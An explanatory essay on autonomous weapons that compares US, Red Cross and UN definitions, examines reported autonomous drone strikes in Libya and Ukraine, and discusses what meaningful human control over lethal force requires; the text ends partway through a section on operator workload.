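# AI-controlled robots in war: autonomy, human control of lethal force, and the lessons of nuclear false alarms

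## What it means for a weapon to be autonomous

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Navies have had such weapons since at least 1980, when the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships carry as a last defence against incoming missiles, entered service. More than twenty states have since adopted it from the United States Navy, according to international lawyer Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). For most of that time, autonomous weapons were used against missiles, aircraft, radars and warships, in places with few or no civilians. Machine learning and better sensors are now widening the range of both targets and places.

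States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They disagree about how much of a decision to use force a person may hand to a machine. Some of the arguments draw on false alarms during the Cold War. More than once, most famously in September 1983, early-warning systems reported a nuclear attack that was not happening, and people decided not to act on the report.

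### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is a single use of force against a target, from detecting it to striking it. CNAS, a research institute in Washington, treats it as a sequence of actions that ends in an attack (CNAS, 2021). Soldiers call this sequence a kill chain, and armed forces divide it into steps in different ways. NATO's steps for targets that appear during an operation are find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess.

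Weapons can be compared using the steps of an attack. A person or a sensor detects an object. A person or a machine then identifies it, tracks it, selects it over other possible targets, and decides to attack it now. The weapon strikes, and afterwards somebody assesses whether the strike worked.

| Weapon | Detect | Identify | Track | Select | Decide | Strike | Assess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
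| Landmine | machine | nobody | nobody | disputed | person, in advance | machine | nobody |
| Homing missile | person, with sensors | person | machine | person | person | machine | person |
| Ship's close-in gun | machine | machine | machine | machine | machine, under supervision | machine | machine |
| Loitering munition (Harpy type) | machine | machine | machine | machine | machine | machine | person, if anyone |
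| Remotely piloted drone | person, by camera | person | person, with software help | person | person | person | person |
| Drone with terminal guidance | person, by camera | person | machine, near the end | person | person | machine | person |

The landmine is the crudest of the six. A soldier places and arms it, and it explodes when enough weight presses on its plate, perhaps years later, without any real identification of the target. With a homing missile, the crew find the target, confirm what it is and fire, and the missile's seeker only steers. Some missiles lock on after launch, so the crew fire expecting the seeker to find the target they have in mind. Sari observes that this begins to become something different once the crew widen the search so that the seeker may select any target of a given class within an area.

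The Israeli Harpy already works that way. It is a loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds a target. Its operators launch it into an area they have defined, where it searches for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile signatures, and attacks a match without further human confirmation. The Phalanx carries out even more of the chain by itself, including checking whether it has destroyed the target, but a sailor stands by who can stop it.

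With a remotely piloted drone, a person still performs nearly every step, but from a distant screen. Terminal guidance software takes over a small part of that work by steering the drone through the last part of its flight to a target a person has already chosen. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) discusses it as "last mile targeting", for drones that have little autonomy otherwise or that lose contact with their operators. For example, an operator picks out a tank on the screen, and the software keeps the drone aimed at it if jamming (radio interference that cuts the drone's link to its operator or its satellite navigation) blanks the picture in the last seconds.

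None of these machines handles all of target selection. In NATO's deliberate targeting, political leaders first decide which sets of targets may be attacked. Analysts then build a file on each candidate, reviewers check whether it is a lawful military objective, and staff rank those that pass on a list. The crew carrying out the attack must still confirm that they have found the listed target. Sari concludes that target selection is a series of narrowing steps, and that a weapon takes over only the final part. A weapon that did all of it would need onboard computing power close to that of an intelligence centre, and the ability to judge how far to trust a source.

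### Steps, software and time alone

People may call one weapon more autonomous than another because it performs more steps itself, runs more complex software, or acts alone for longer and over a wider area. A weapon can rank high on one of these measures and low on another. A landmine performs very few steps and has no software, but it can act alone for decades. The Phalanx performs every step using fairly simple rules, but it acts alone only for seconds at a time and close to its ship. A drone with terminal guidance may carry image-recognition software far more sophisticated than anything in the Phalanx and use it only to finish a flight that a person aimed.

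Engineers commonly use the words automatic, automated and autonomous to grade how sophisticated software is. An automatic device, such as a mine or a thermostat, responds to one trigger in one fixed way. An automated system follows a longer set of rules, and an engineer could in principle work out the result beforehand. An autonomous system, in this strict sense, pursues a goal by means that its designers did not spell out. The boundaries are vague, but some governments have relied on them. Sari reports that in 2018 the United Kingdom argued at the UN talks that a gun such as the Phalanx can detect a target using parameters set by its controller, but cannot both detect and select one by its own reasoning. On that view, a machine could perform every step of an engagement and still be merely automated. But nobody has a test for where a long set of rules ends and reasoning begins, and in either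 case a person is no longer involved in the engagement. The most important definitions in the present debate are therefore based on what the machine does without a person, regardless of how sophisticated its software is.

Time and area matter for a different reason, which is that what the operator knew at launch goes out of date. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that promotes the laws of war, gives an example in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Soldiers borrow a civilian bus, which makes it a lawful target, and then give it back. A weapon launched while the soldiers have the bus may strike it after they return it, when it is full of civilians. A warship or a military radar is much less likely to change its status while the weapon is in the air.

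### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and no person can intervene in time.

The phrase "in the loop" covers several degrees of human control. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) use a five-level scale, and three of the levels would count as in the loop. A person may choose the target and start the attack unaided, choose among several targets that a program suggests, or approve the one target that a program has picked. The person who only approves may be doing very little. The other two levels match "on the loop", where a program attacks while someone who can abort supervises it, and "out of the loop", where it attacks on goals fixed at activation with no further human involvement.

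Whether a person is on the loop or out of it depends as much on the time available to intervene as on the weapon's design. A sailor with a stop button is on the loop when a slow drone approaches, but in practice out of it when a missile leaves two seconds to react. A radio link jammed partway through a flight can also put the operator out of the loop. Knowing whether a person is on the loop does not settle whether they have meaningful human control. Under that standard, proposed by campaigners and many states, a person must understand, direct and be able to stop a use of force, not merely approve it.

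A weapon can be autonomous without its human being out of the loop. The Phalanx, for example, is autonomous even when a sailor is watching it. A missile that nobody can call back still has a human in the loop if a person approved that particular engagement before firing.

### Three definitions

The definitions of "autonomous weapons" used at the Pentagon, the Red Cross and the UN talks all describe weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, but they differ in the details. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, slightly exaggerates in complaining that no one can agree on what the term means.

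The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) shows that this definition expressly includes weapons whose operators can override them. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the 2012 version had "human operator" where the current one has only "operator", but the change seems to matter little because the directive still defines an operator as a person. A semi-autonomous weapon, which the Pentagon treats as a separate category, is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

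The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) starts from nearly the same words, then adds that after activation, information from sensors triggers the use of force whenever it fits a generalized "target profile". *Target profiles* (2020), by the British campaign group Article 36, explains the term as the set of conditions under which such a system will apply force, such as a shape, heat signature, speed or weight. The user therefore does not know which particular thing the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where. The ICRC's definition excludes weapons that are autonomous only in navigation or in "locking on" to pre-defined targets.

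A Group of Governmental Experts at the UN talks spent three years on a draft. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening. A year earlier the draft read "identify and/or select". The new wording covers fewer weapons because a machine must do both. Under the December draft, a weapon still counts if a person has set the target parameters, or if it damages objects without killing anyone. In 2026 the group excluded cases in which the attackers themselves determine the specific target or group of targets.

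The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chairman told delegates in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) counted 128 countries. Shortly before the adoption, the chairman said in a United Nations transcript that the wording depends on what a system can do and that the group had rejected tests based on its designed purpose. Intended use therefore does not decide how a system is classified under the UN text, but it can under American policy. The Pentagon may call a drone semi-autonomous if the drone can choose targets itself but the Pentagon intends it only for targets that an operator has chosen.

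| | Core test | Landmine | Drone sent to a named site that picks its own aim point |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Defense | selects and engages without further operator intervention | outside, by name | semi-autonomous if an operator selected the target or specific group |
| ICRC | sensors and a target profile trigger force | inside | outside if it only locks on to a fixed target; inside if it chooses among objects |
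| UN text | capable of identifying, selecting and engaging | left to another protocol | outside if people determined the specific target or group; inside if they set only a class |

### The landmine and the named site

A landmine fits the ICRC's definition because, once a person has armed it, it explodes when a sensor registers enough weight. The ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons, though "unsophisticated" ones. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which contains the American definition, explicitly excludes mines from its scope. The UN group has treated mines as a matter for Amended Protocol II, an older agreement on mines and booby-traps under the same convention.

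Mines seem to be left out more because they already have a treaty than because they work in a clearly different way. Sari defends the exclusion on principle, arguing that to select is to prefer one candidate to another by some criterion, while a mine makes no comparison and reacts to whatever disturbs it. That is a fair reading of the word "select", but a Harpy that finds a single radar in its area doesn't compare candidates either. It only checks one object against a profile. The Harpy's profile is much finer than the mine's, but a mine that could tell a tank from a lorry by its magnetic signature would fall somewhere between the two.

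The drone is harder to classify, because the answer depends on exactly what its operator specifies. Suppose the operator sends it to a fuel depot to hit one particular storage tank, and the software only picks the weakest point on that tank. None of the definitions counts the drone as autonomous in this case, because the operator chose the target. If the operator instead names the depot and the drone attacks any military truck it finds there, the operator has set only the class of target and the area, and the drone selects the individual trucks. The ICRC's definition covers this case. So does the UN text, by the United Nations chairman's account, because the system determines which members of the class to engage. Whether the American definition covers it depends on whether "any truck at the depot" is a specific target group, which can be argued either way.

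The definitions differ on a case in between, where the operator has seen a particular column of trucks parked at the depot and the drone selects one by its own criteria. The chairman said the UN text does not cover almost this same case, a formation that the attackers have themselves identified. The Pentagon would classify the drone as semi-autonomous. Under the ICRC's wording it is probably autonomous, because nobody chose the specific truck.

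The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that Bangladesh, Panama and Colombia supported the ICRC's request to replace "specific group of targets" with "group of specific targets", which would require a person to determine every member of the group. Ireland called the exclusion a loophole, arguing that the operator's judgement about the target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the farther it goes. Spain and South Korea thought the extra "specific" added little or nothing. The chairman's closing statement still used "specific group of targets".

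Sari argues that the whole discussion puts too much weight on the words that join "identify" to "select", and should focus on how the operator and the machine divide the work. The depot example supports this, because the same drone with the same software meets the definitions or falls outside them depending on what a person decided before launch.

### Why "AI" and "autonomous" are not synonyms

Most autonomous weapons that armed forces have used so far involve little or no artificial intelligence. The American advocacy group ARI describes the software of older air-defence systems, such as the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot, as plain if-then rules, in which a given input yields a given output and engineers can trace why. The Dutch research centre HCSS (2025) distinguishes between automating a function and the technique used to automate it, and uses anti-personnel mines to show that automation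 can be ethically troubling without AI. By contrast, a robot that learns to steer around obstacles uses AI for a task that few people find troubling.

Machine learning changes where such weapons can operate and how well people can predict their behaviour. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, note that the UN group has mostly kept its language neutral about technology, although the worry behind the talks is learning systems that could work in open, changing surroundings and pick out individual people. Such a system learns its rules from examples and may fail without warning when conditions no longer resemble those examples. ARI mentions a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would perform badly over Russia or Germany.

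Much military AI does not carry out attacks. Some of it schedules maintenance or moves supplies. Decision-support systems, which propose targets or courses of action for a person to accept or reject, are the kind most closely tied to killing. Wood and colleagues write that armed forces have had these systems since the 1970s, at first as elaborate decision trees. Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, runs image recognition over drone video and marks objects of interest. ARI cites press reports that American forces used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, inside Maven during the 2026 war with Iran. Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-checks telephone, image and location data and flags matches for people to verify.

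An autonomous weapon operates only in the phase of targeting when the attack is carried out, whereas a decision-support system may also shape the goals, the target lists and the choice of weapon. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target can strike it at once, but the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person acts on it. An officer who approves every recommendation is still formally in the loop, and Blanchard and Bruun fear that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, will lead people to act on such mistakes.

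Only a human decision separates a program that recommends targets from an autonomous weapon. The UN text refers to a combination of weapons and components, so the system can select targets in the munition or in a computer elsewhere. If a military connects the program to a launcher and removes the officer who approves its recommendations, the combination is an autonomous weapon, even though neither the program nor the launcher has changed.

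## Weapons reported to have chosen their own targets

Public reports describe three cases in which a weapon using machine learning may have chosen its own target where people were present: in Libya in 2020, in eastern Ukraine in 2024, and in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. The evidence for the Libyan case is thin, the evidence for the 2024 case comes from one man's account, and some of the evidence for the Zaporizhzhia case is physical.

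### Libya, 2020

In March 2020 the forces of Libya's Government of National Accord, backed by the UN and Turkey, broke out of Tripoli and drove back the army of Khalifa Haftar, the eastern commander who had besieged the city. A UN panel of experts described the fighting in a report a year later, and Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints the relevant paragraphs. The panel wrote that drones "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating soldiers. It said they included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes, and called it a lethal autonomous weapon system. According to the panel, these weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator, "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

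The panel claimed less than the several publications that took this to be the first time robots had hunted people on their own. It attributed the attacks to unmanned combat aircraft "or" autonomous weapons, without separating the two. A weapon that can attack without a link to its operator may still have had one during these attacks. The panel also did not report that a Kargu-2 killed anybody. It mentioned "significant casualties" in the next paragraph, and James Vincent of The Verge, whose article Rešlová also reprints, took these to be Haftar's troops, but the panel's sentence is about Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, pointed out that the same fighting involved long-range missiles and howitzers, which makes it harder to trace a death to one weapon.

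Turkey denied the story, as did the manufacturer, STM, in Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said that the Turkish forces' procedure for giving the final order left no room for such an attack, and TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* objected that the allegations came from people whose names the panel kept confidential. Turkish military sources gave a fuller account in Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021). They confirmed that the Kargu-2 had been used in Libya several times, but said that it flew by itself only as far as the target area, where operators on the ground decided whether to strike. The panel's sources and the Turkish military sources, all unnamed, therefore disagree about who selected the targets and decided to attack.

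STM's publicity counts a little against the denial. The company advertised a mode in which the Kargu-2 attacks without a link, and software that works against vehicles and people. Zachary Kallenborn, a drone researcher, concluded in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021) that the weapon can attack people autonomously, though outsiders do not know whether anyone used it that way. There is some doubt about that capability too. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* that arms makers' claims about artificial intelligence are often barely credible. It said the drones may only have locked on to targets and followed them by camera, much as a heat-seeking missile follows an engine.

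Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, thought the argument about a first robot killing was misguided. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), he asked instead whether the drone could tell a fighter from a farmer with a rifle, or recognise that a wounded man in a retreating column can no longer fight. That question is more pressing for the Kargu-2 than for the radar-hunting Harpy, because STM designed the Kargu-2 for use against people. The mode the operators used still matters, because the software never had to make those distinctions if a person watched the video and gave the order.

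### The test near Chasiv Yar, 2024

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported that Ukraine had tested fully autonomous drones in combat two years earlier. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who spoke at a Ukrainian embassy press event. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) summarises the article.

By Kokhanovskyy's account, reported by the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, ten quadcopters flew a programmed route of three to five kilometres near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in about ten minutes. They then switched to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched the area and attacked what it found, with no link and no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Pilots later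 flew other drones over the area to check the result, which was "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

People chose the area and the time, and the drones did everything from detection to strike. If this account is accurate, the drones were autonomous weapons under the American, Red Cross and UN definitions, because nobody had selected a particular target. It is less clear how specifically the software identified targets. Kokhanovskyy's description suggests that it recognised people and vehicles but did not distinguish soldiers from civilians. If so, the operators would have had to protect civilians by choosing an area where none remained.

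This account depends entirely on Kokhanovskyy's word. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and probably never will. Kokhanovskyy makes drones and wants Ukraine to relax its rules on autonomy, so he benefits if people believe the technology works. But he was describing something that Ukraine's rules now forbid, at an event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, so he is less likely to have made it up outright.

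Even if his account was honest, nobody watched the drones strike. The two sides were fighting hard over Chasiv Yar, and artillery or piloted drones could have killed the soldiers whom the later flight found. Ten drones also seems a lot for two or so soldiers and a truck. Either several hit the same target or some hit nothing, and without video the team could hardly tell which. The reported death toll has also changed in retelling. Kokhanovskyy's "couple" of soldiers became "several" in dev.ua's version and "at least two" in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026).

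New Scientist described the mission as a one-off, and Ukraine is not known to have fielded the drones more widely. One academic the magazine consulted inferred that the test had shown the military advantage of keeping people in the loop. That may be right, but Ukraine's ban on such attacks would explain the lack of further use equally well.

### Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. One exploded near sheltering civilians and killed three of them: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times reported on 24 August that an experimental AI system alone had guided the drone, a Molniya. The newspaper relied on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage of that drone and other Molniyas that struck the city.

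Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the experts' evidence. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones contained a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia robotics computer that costs a few hundred dollars. The developers had not encrypted its contents, so the experts could read the code and view stored images of the terrain, which would help the drone stay on course. They said the code showed what kinds of object the drone would recognise and attack. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reported that these included propane tanks.

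The experts reconstructed the attack from this. Operators chose the petrol station and programmed the drone to fly there. As it approached, the drone picked its own final target, apparently a propane tank. It failed to get around a building near the station and exploded before reaching the tank.

The missing antenna is strong evidence that nobody steered the drone after launch or could have called it off. It does not show that the drone chose its own target, since a drone without an antenna can also fly to fixed coordinates. The evidence that it chose is the code, and the public account of what the code does comes from experts on one side of the war. Reporters saw the wreckage of two drones and photographed the computer inside each, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own. But the wreckage of the drone that killed the three does not appear in the newspaper's article.

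It is also unclear how far into its flight the fatal drone was when it failed. The Insider describes it as selecting a target during the final stretch. If it hit the building before its software had selected a tank, the deaths came from a navigation failure, not from machine selection. Either way, the three people were not its intended target. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop, which fits the evidence about the missing link. That is a different claim from saying that a machine chose to kill civilians. A pilot watching the video might have noticed the building, or the people beside it, and turned away, but might also have crashed.

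Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators selected a category of target and not a victim, but they did select one particular station, so the case is much like that of the drone sent to a fuel depot. The UN text would cover the Molniya if its task was to attack any propane tank it found at the station, but probably not if the station was the target and the tank was just the best place to hit it.

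Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. It is much better documented than the other two cases. The Ukrainians had found similar wreckage before July, and they say Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May.

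### What drones in Ukraine ordinarily do

Most of the AI in Ukrainian and Russian attack drones only guides the drone, in the last part of its flight, to a target that an operator has already chosen. Meduza reports that neither army has so far used machine vision at scale for anything else. The practice has spread quickly. In 2025 neither side was yet fielding AI drones at scale, according to a report quoted in the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. By January 2026, Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026) described both armies using drones that sometimes completed the last seconds of an attack alone.

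CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that the range at which onboard software recognises a target had grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and up to two kilometres in the best conditions. A longer range lets the operator hand control to the software earlier, when jamming is less likely to have cut the link. It also leaves more time for the situation at the target to change after a human last looks at it.

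Ukraine's interceptor drones divide the work in a similar way. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, announced a system for shooting down Shaheds, the attack drones that Russia launches in large numbers. He said it automates 95% of an interception, from launch to impact. According to prm.ua, an operator watches the targets in the air, selects one and orders the attack, and the interceptor then follows and hits it. The operator's 5% therefore includes the whole decision to attack, which keeps a human in the loop. The target also has no crew, so an error in the automated part is much less likely to kill someone.

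Some reported attacks fall between terminal guidance and full autonomy. Ukraine says that when drones attacking Russian aircraft lost their signal, AI took over from the operators and located and hit the targets. Firstpost cites a 2025 Wall Street Journal report of three Ukrainian drones that flew at night to a Russian position, which people had apparently chosen, and determined among themselves when to strike.

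Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Accounts of the underlying rule differ. Small Wars Journal describes a ban on using AI in the final stage of an interception. Tom's Hardware describes a ban on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of humans, under which software may steer a drone all the way to its target but may not choose the person it kills. The second version fits Ukrainian practice much better, because the first, taken literally, would outlaw the terminal guidance that Ukraine uses every day.

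Officials at the embassy event said that the government was discussing with defence companies whether to relax the limit. In June 2026 Fedorov called cheap drones that search for targets and destroy them "the next step", according to dev.ua's *Fedorov*. He has also said that Ukraine is testing systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select targets independently. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests. If the systems attack only equipment, they may comply with a ban that protects people, though an attack on a truck could kill its driver. Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a human only at the last step, Small Wars Journal reports.

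### Why a strike leaves so little to check

To find out whether a person chose a target, an investigator looks for evidence that someone was controlling the weapon. The pilot of an ordinary drone receives video and sends commands, so there may be a recording, a control log, or a radio signal that the other side intercepted. A drone that flies without a link to a pilot leaves none of these. Small Wars Journal warns that this lack of evidence makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny.

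Castellanos-Jankiewicz goes further and considers it impossible to verify what a drone saw or targeted after it has flown through jamming. That seems slightly too strong, since some of the Zaporizhzhia drones failed to explode and investigators could still read their computers. But the investigators were lucky that this happened and that the files were unencrypted. Russian developers can encrypt the next version, and a warhead that works destroys much of the evidence.

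Radio silence by itself is weak evidence that a drone chose its own target. Jamming may have cut the link after an operator chose the target, in which case the drone was using ordinary terminal guidance. Both armies also control drones through long fibre-optic cables, which let a pilot see and steer without a radio signal. An investigator needs the wreck to rule out these explanations, and even the wreck may not be enough. Ukrainian intelligence found the same Nvidia computer in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom, but depending on its software, such a computer may hold a course, follow a target that a person has marked or search for one itself.

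Attacks by weapons with both manual and autonomous modes are even harder to investigate. Kallenborn observed that a Kargu-2 attacking autonomously looks exactly like one under manual control, and UNIDIR doubts that taking a weapon apart will always reveal what it can do. A full copy of the software would show that an autonomous mode exists, but an investigator would need a record of the flight to learn whether the operators had switched it on. The people who launched the weapon are the most likely to have that record.

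People who know whether a weapon chose its own target have reasons to conceal it or to exaggerate. STM advertised the Kargu-2's autonomy to customers, then denied its use after the UN panel wrote about it. Kokhanovskyy spoke openly, but he was describing his own industry's product. In mid-November 2026, Castellanos-Jankiewicz cited only the 2024 test and the Zaporizhzhia strike as cases in which such machines had killed. The test came to light through a manufacturer's remarks two years later, and the strike through wreckage that happened to be readable, so there may well have been others known only to the units involved.

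## What counts as human control over lethal force

A person can be in the loop, in the sense that no attack happens unless they press a button, and still have no meaningful control over what the weapon does. Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) gives the example of a person who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on, without any other information. Even a complete record of a strike might show only that someone pressed a button.

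A person controls an attack, rather than just pressing a button, when they know enough about the target and the weapon, have time to judge, have the authority to refuse, and can stop the attack. Other lists differ slightly. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) requires that a person can understand what the system is doing, monitor it, step in, and answer for the outcome. Answering for the outcome is perhaps better seen as a result of control than as part of it, since it is hard to blame someone for an attack they could neither understand nor prevent.

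Knowing the target means knowing what it is and who is near it, while knowing the weapon means being able to predict what it will do where it is used and when it will fail. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) describes effective control over an autonomous system as the ability to predict its behavior and to correct it when it does something its operator did not intend.

A supervisor needs time to correct an automatic weapon's mistake, and the risk depends on how much damage the weapon can do in the meantime. Suppose an automatic gun fires at a new target every five seconds and begins to mistake friendly aircraft for enemy ones. If its supervisor needs twenty seconds to realise this and ten more to shut it down, the gun attacks six friendly aircraft before it stops. A gun that waits for approval before each shot would attack none, if the person approving the shots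 notices the mistake.

The authority to refuse depends more on the organisation than on the machine. An officer ordered to approve every target above a certain score may have very little control, even with good information and a working stop button.

### Meaningful control and appropriate judgment

Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" (Moyes, 2016, *Key elements of meaningful human control*). The words "over individual attacks" matter because a commander who approves a whole operation has not necessarily controlled each attack within it. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* traces the idea to three elements in a 2013 report by Article 36: information, action and accountability. The people planning an attack need to know the target's surroundings and why the system suggested that target. A person must take a positive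 step to start the attack, and someone must answer for it. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) also requires the technology to be predictable, reliable and transparent.

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, developed their definition of human control from the weapons that armed forces already use. It requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, and to know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful. Designers must also have tested the weapon, and operators must be trained to control it effectively.

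None of this requires the ability to recall the weapon. Horowitz and Scharre argued in Just Security that if a definition rules out many weapons that armies have used for decades without controversy, it must fail to capture what is new about autonomy. A gunner cannot recall a shell, but few people would say that the gunner has lost control of it. However, a shell lands within a minute or two, while a Harpy may circle for hours, so its crew's knowledge has far longer to go out of date. The ability to stop a weapon seems to matter more the longer it acts alone.

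In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more abstract test of meaningful human control, with two conditions. The first, tracking, requires a system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, tracing, requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it. A system can pass this test without anyone watching it, and having a person press the button is not enough to pass. Tracking is hard for present weapons to achieve because, for example, a drone that attacks anything shaped like a tank does not respond to a crew climbing out with their hands up.

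The United States has avoided the word "control". Directive 3000.09 instead requires weapons to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the commanders and operators who use them. The appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and a commander may exercise all of the judgment before launch. The American standard can therefore permit a weapon that searches a large area for hours, out of contact, and attacks whatever fits its target profile, if its commander had good reason to expect it to find only lawful targets. Article 36's standard does not permit this, because nobody would have judged the individual attacks.

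Cases that "control" permits but "judgment" forbids are harder to find. At the UN talks in 2016, American delegates suggested that an operator who controls every function of a weapon but approves its recommendations by reflex exercises hardly any judgement. This case is almost identical to the fire button, which Article 36 regards as a failure of meaningful control. The two sides agree that reflexive approval is inadequate, but disagree about whether a judgement made hours earlier, about a class of targets, is enough.

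The directive does not cover decision-support systems, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*, so it sets no level of judgement for an officer who approves targets from a list that software has ranked.

Both phrases are vague. In *Taming Killer Robots*, a US Air University paper, Cook calls meaningful human control a useless and potentially harmful standard unless it is refined. A more recent article in Just Security raises the questions of who must exercise the control, when, and under what limits. Article 36 has itself called the term a placeholder. "Appropriate" is no more exact, and in practice it lets the armed force that wants to use the weapon decide what the word means.

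### Control before the attack

People can exercise control at three stages. Engineers do so by deciding what a weapon can recognise and by testing how it behaves. Commanders do so before launch by limiting the area, the time and the types of target. An operator does so at the moment of attack by approving or stopping it.

There is a good case for relying on the first two stages. Designers have years and a commander's staff may have days, with lawyers and intelligence files to consult, while the operator may have a few seconds and a small picture on a screen. Against an incoming missile, a decision made beforehand may be the only useful one. Limits on area and time also keep working when jamming cuts the link. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* says that "in a perfect world" AI could free people from technical detail to spend more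 time on higher-level choices, such as compliance with the laws of war.

Limits on target type work best when a target's status does not change. A tank remains a military object wherever it drives, but a soldier may surrender after the commander has set the limits. The ICRC (2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature. Article 36 (2024) also calls for a ban on systems that target people, along with duties to ensure human control over other systems.

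The weakness of early control is that it depends on prediction. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that tests and simulations give only a partial picture of how AI systems fail, and that data from one war may be a poor guide to another. Military buyers may not even check that human oversight is possible. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applied the Pentagon's rules for buying software to an imaginary targeting program and found no fixed mechanism for verifying, before the program moved from planning to execution, that meaningful human oversight was technically possible.

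ARI draws the opposite lesson from such failings and wants more effort at the design stage. It argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field, so Congress should make developers show that a system is robust and explainable before the Pentagon awards a contract. This seems right but incomplete. If designers give an operator no way to see why the software chose a target, nobody can restore that condition of control in the last ten seconds before an attack. But designers cannot know in advance who will be standing beside the target. Limits set in advance can replace approval of each attack at sea or against missiles in the air, where little changes and few civilians are present, but they are a much poorer substitute in a town.

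### How approval becomes nominal

An operator at the last stage may have a good display and full authority but still too little time. Suppose one person supervises 60 machines, and each proposes a target every ten minutes. That person has an average of ten seconds to consider each proposal. Doubling the number of machines would halve that time.

| Machines per operator | Proposals per hour | Seconds per proposal |
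|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 300 |
| 10 | 60 | 60 |
| 60 | 360 | 10 |
| 120 | 720 | 5 |

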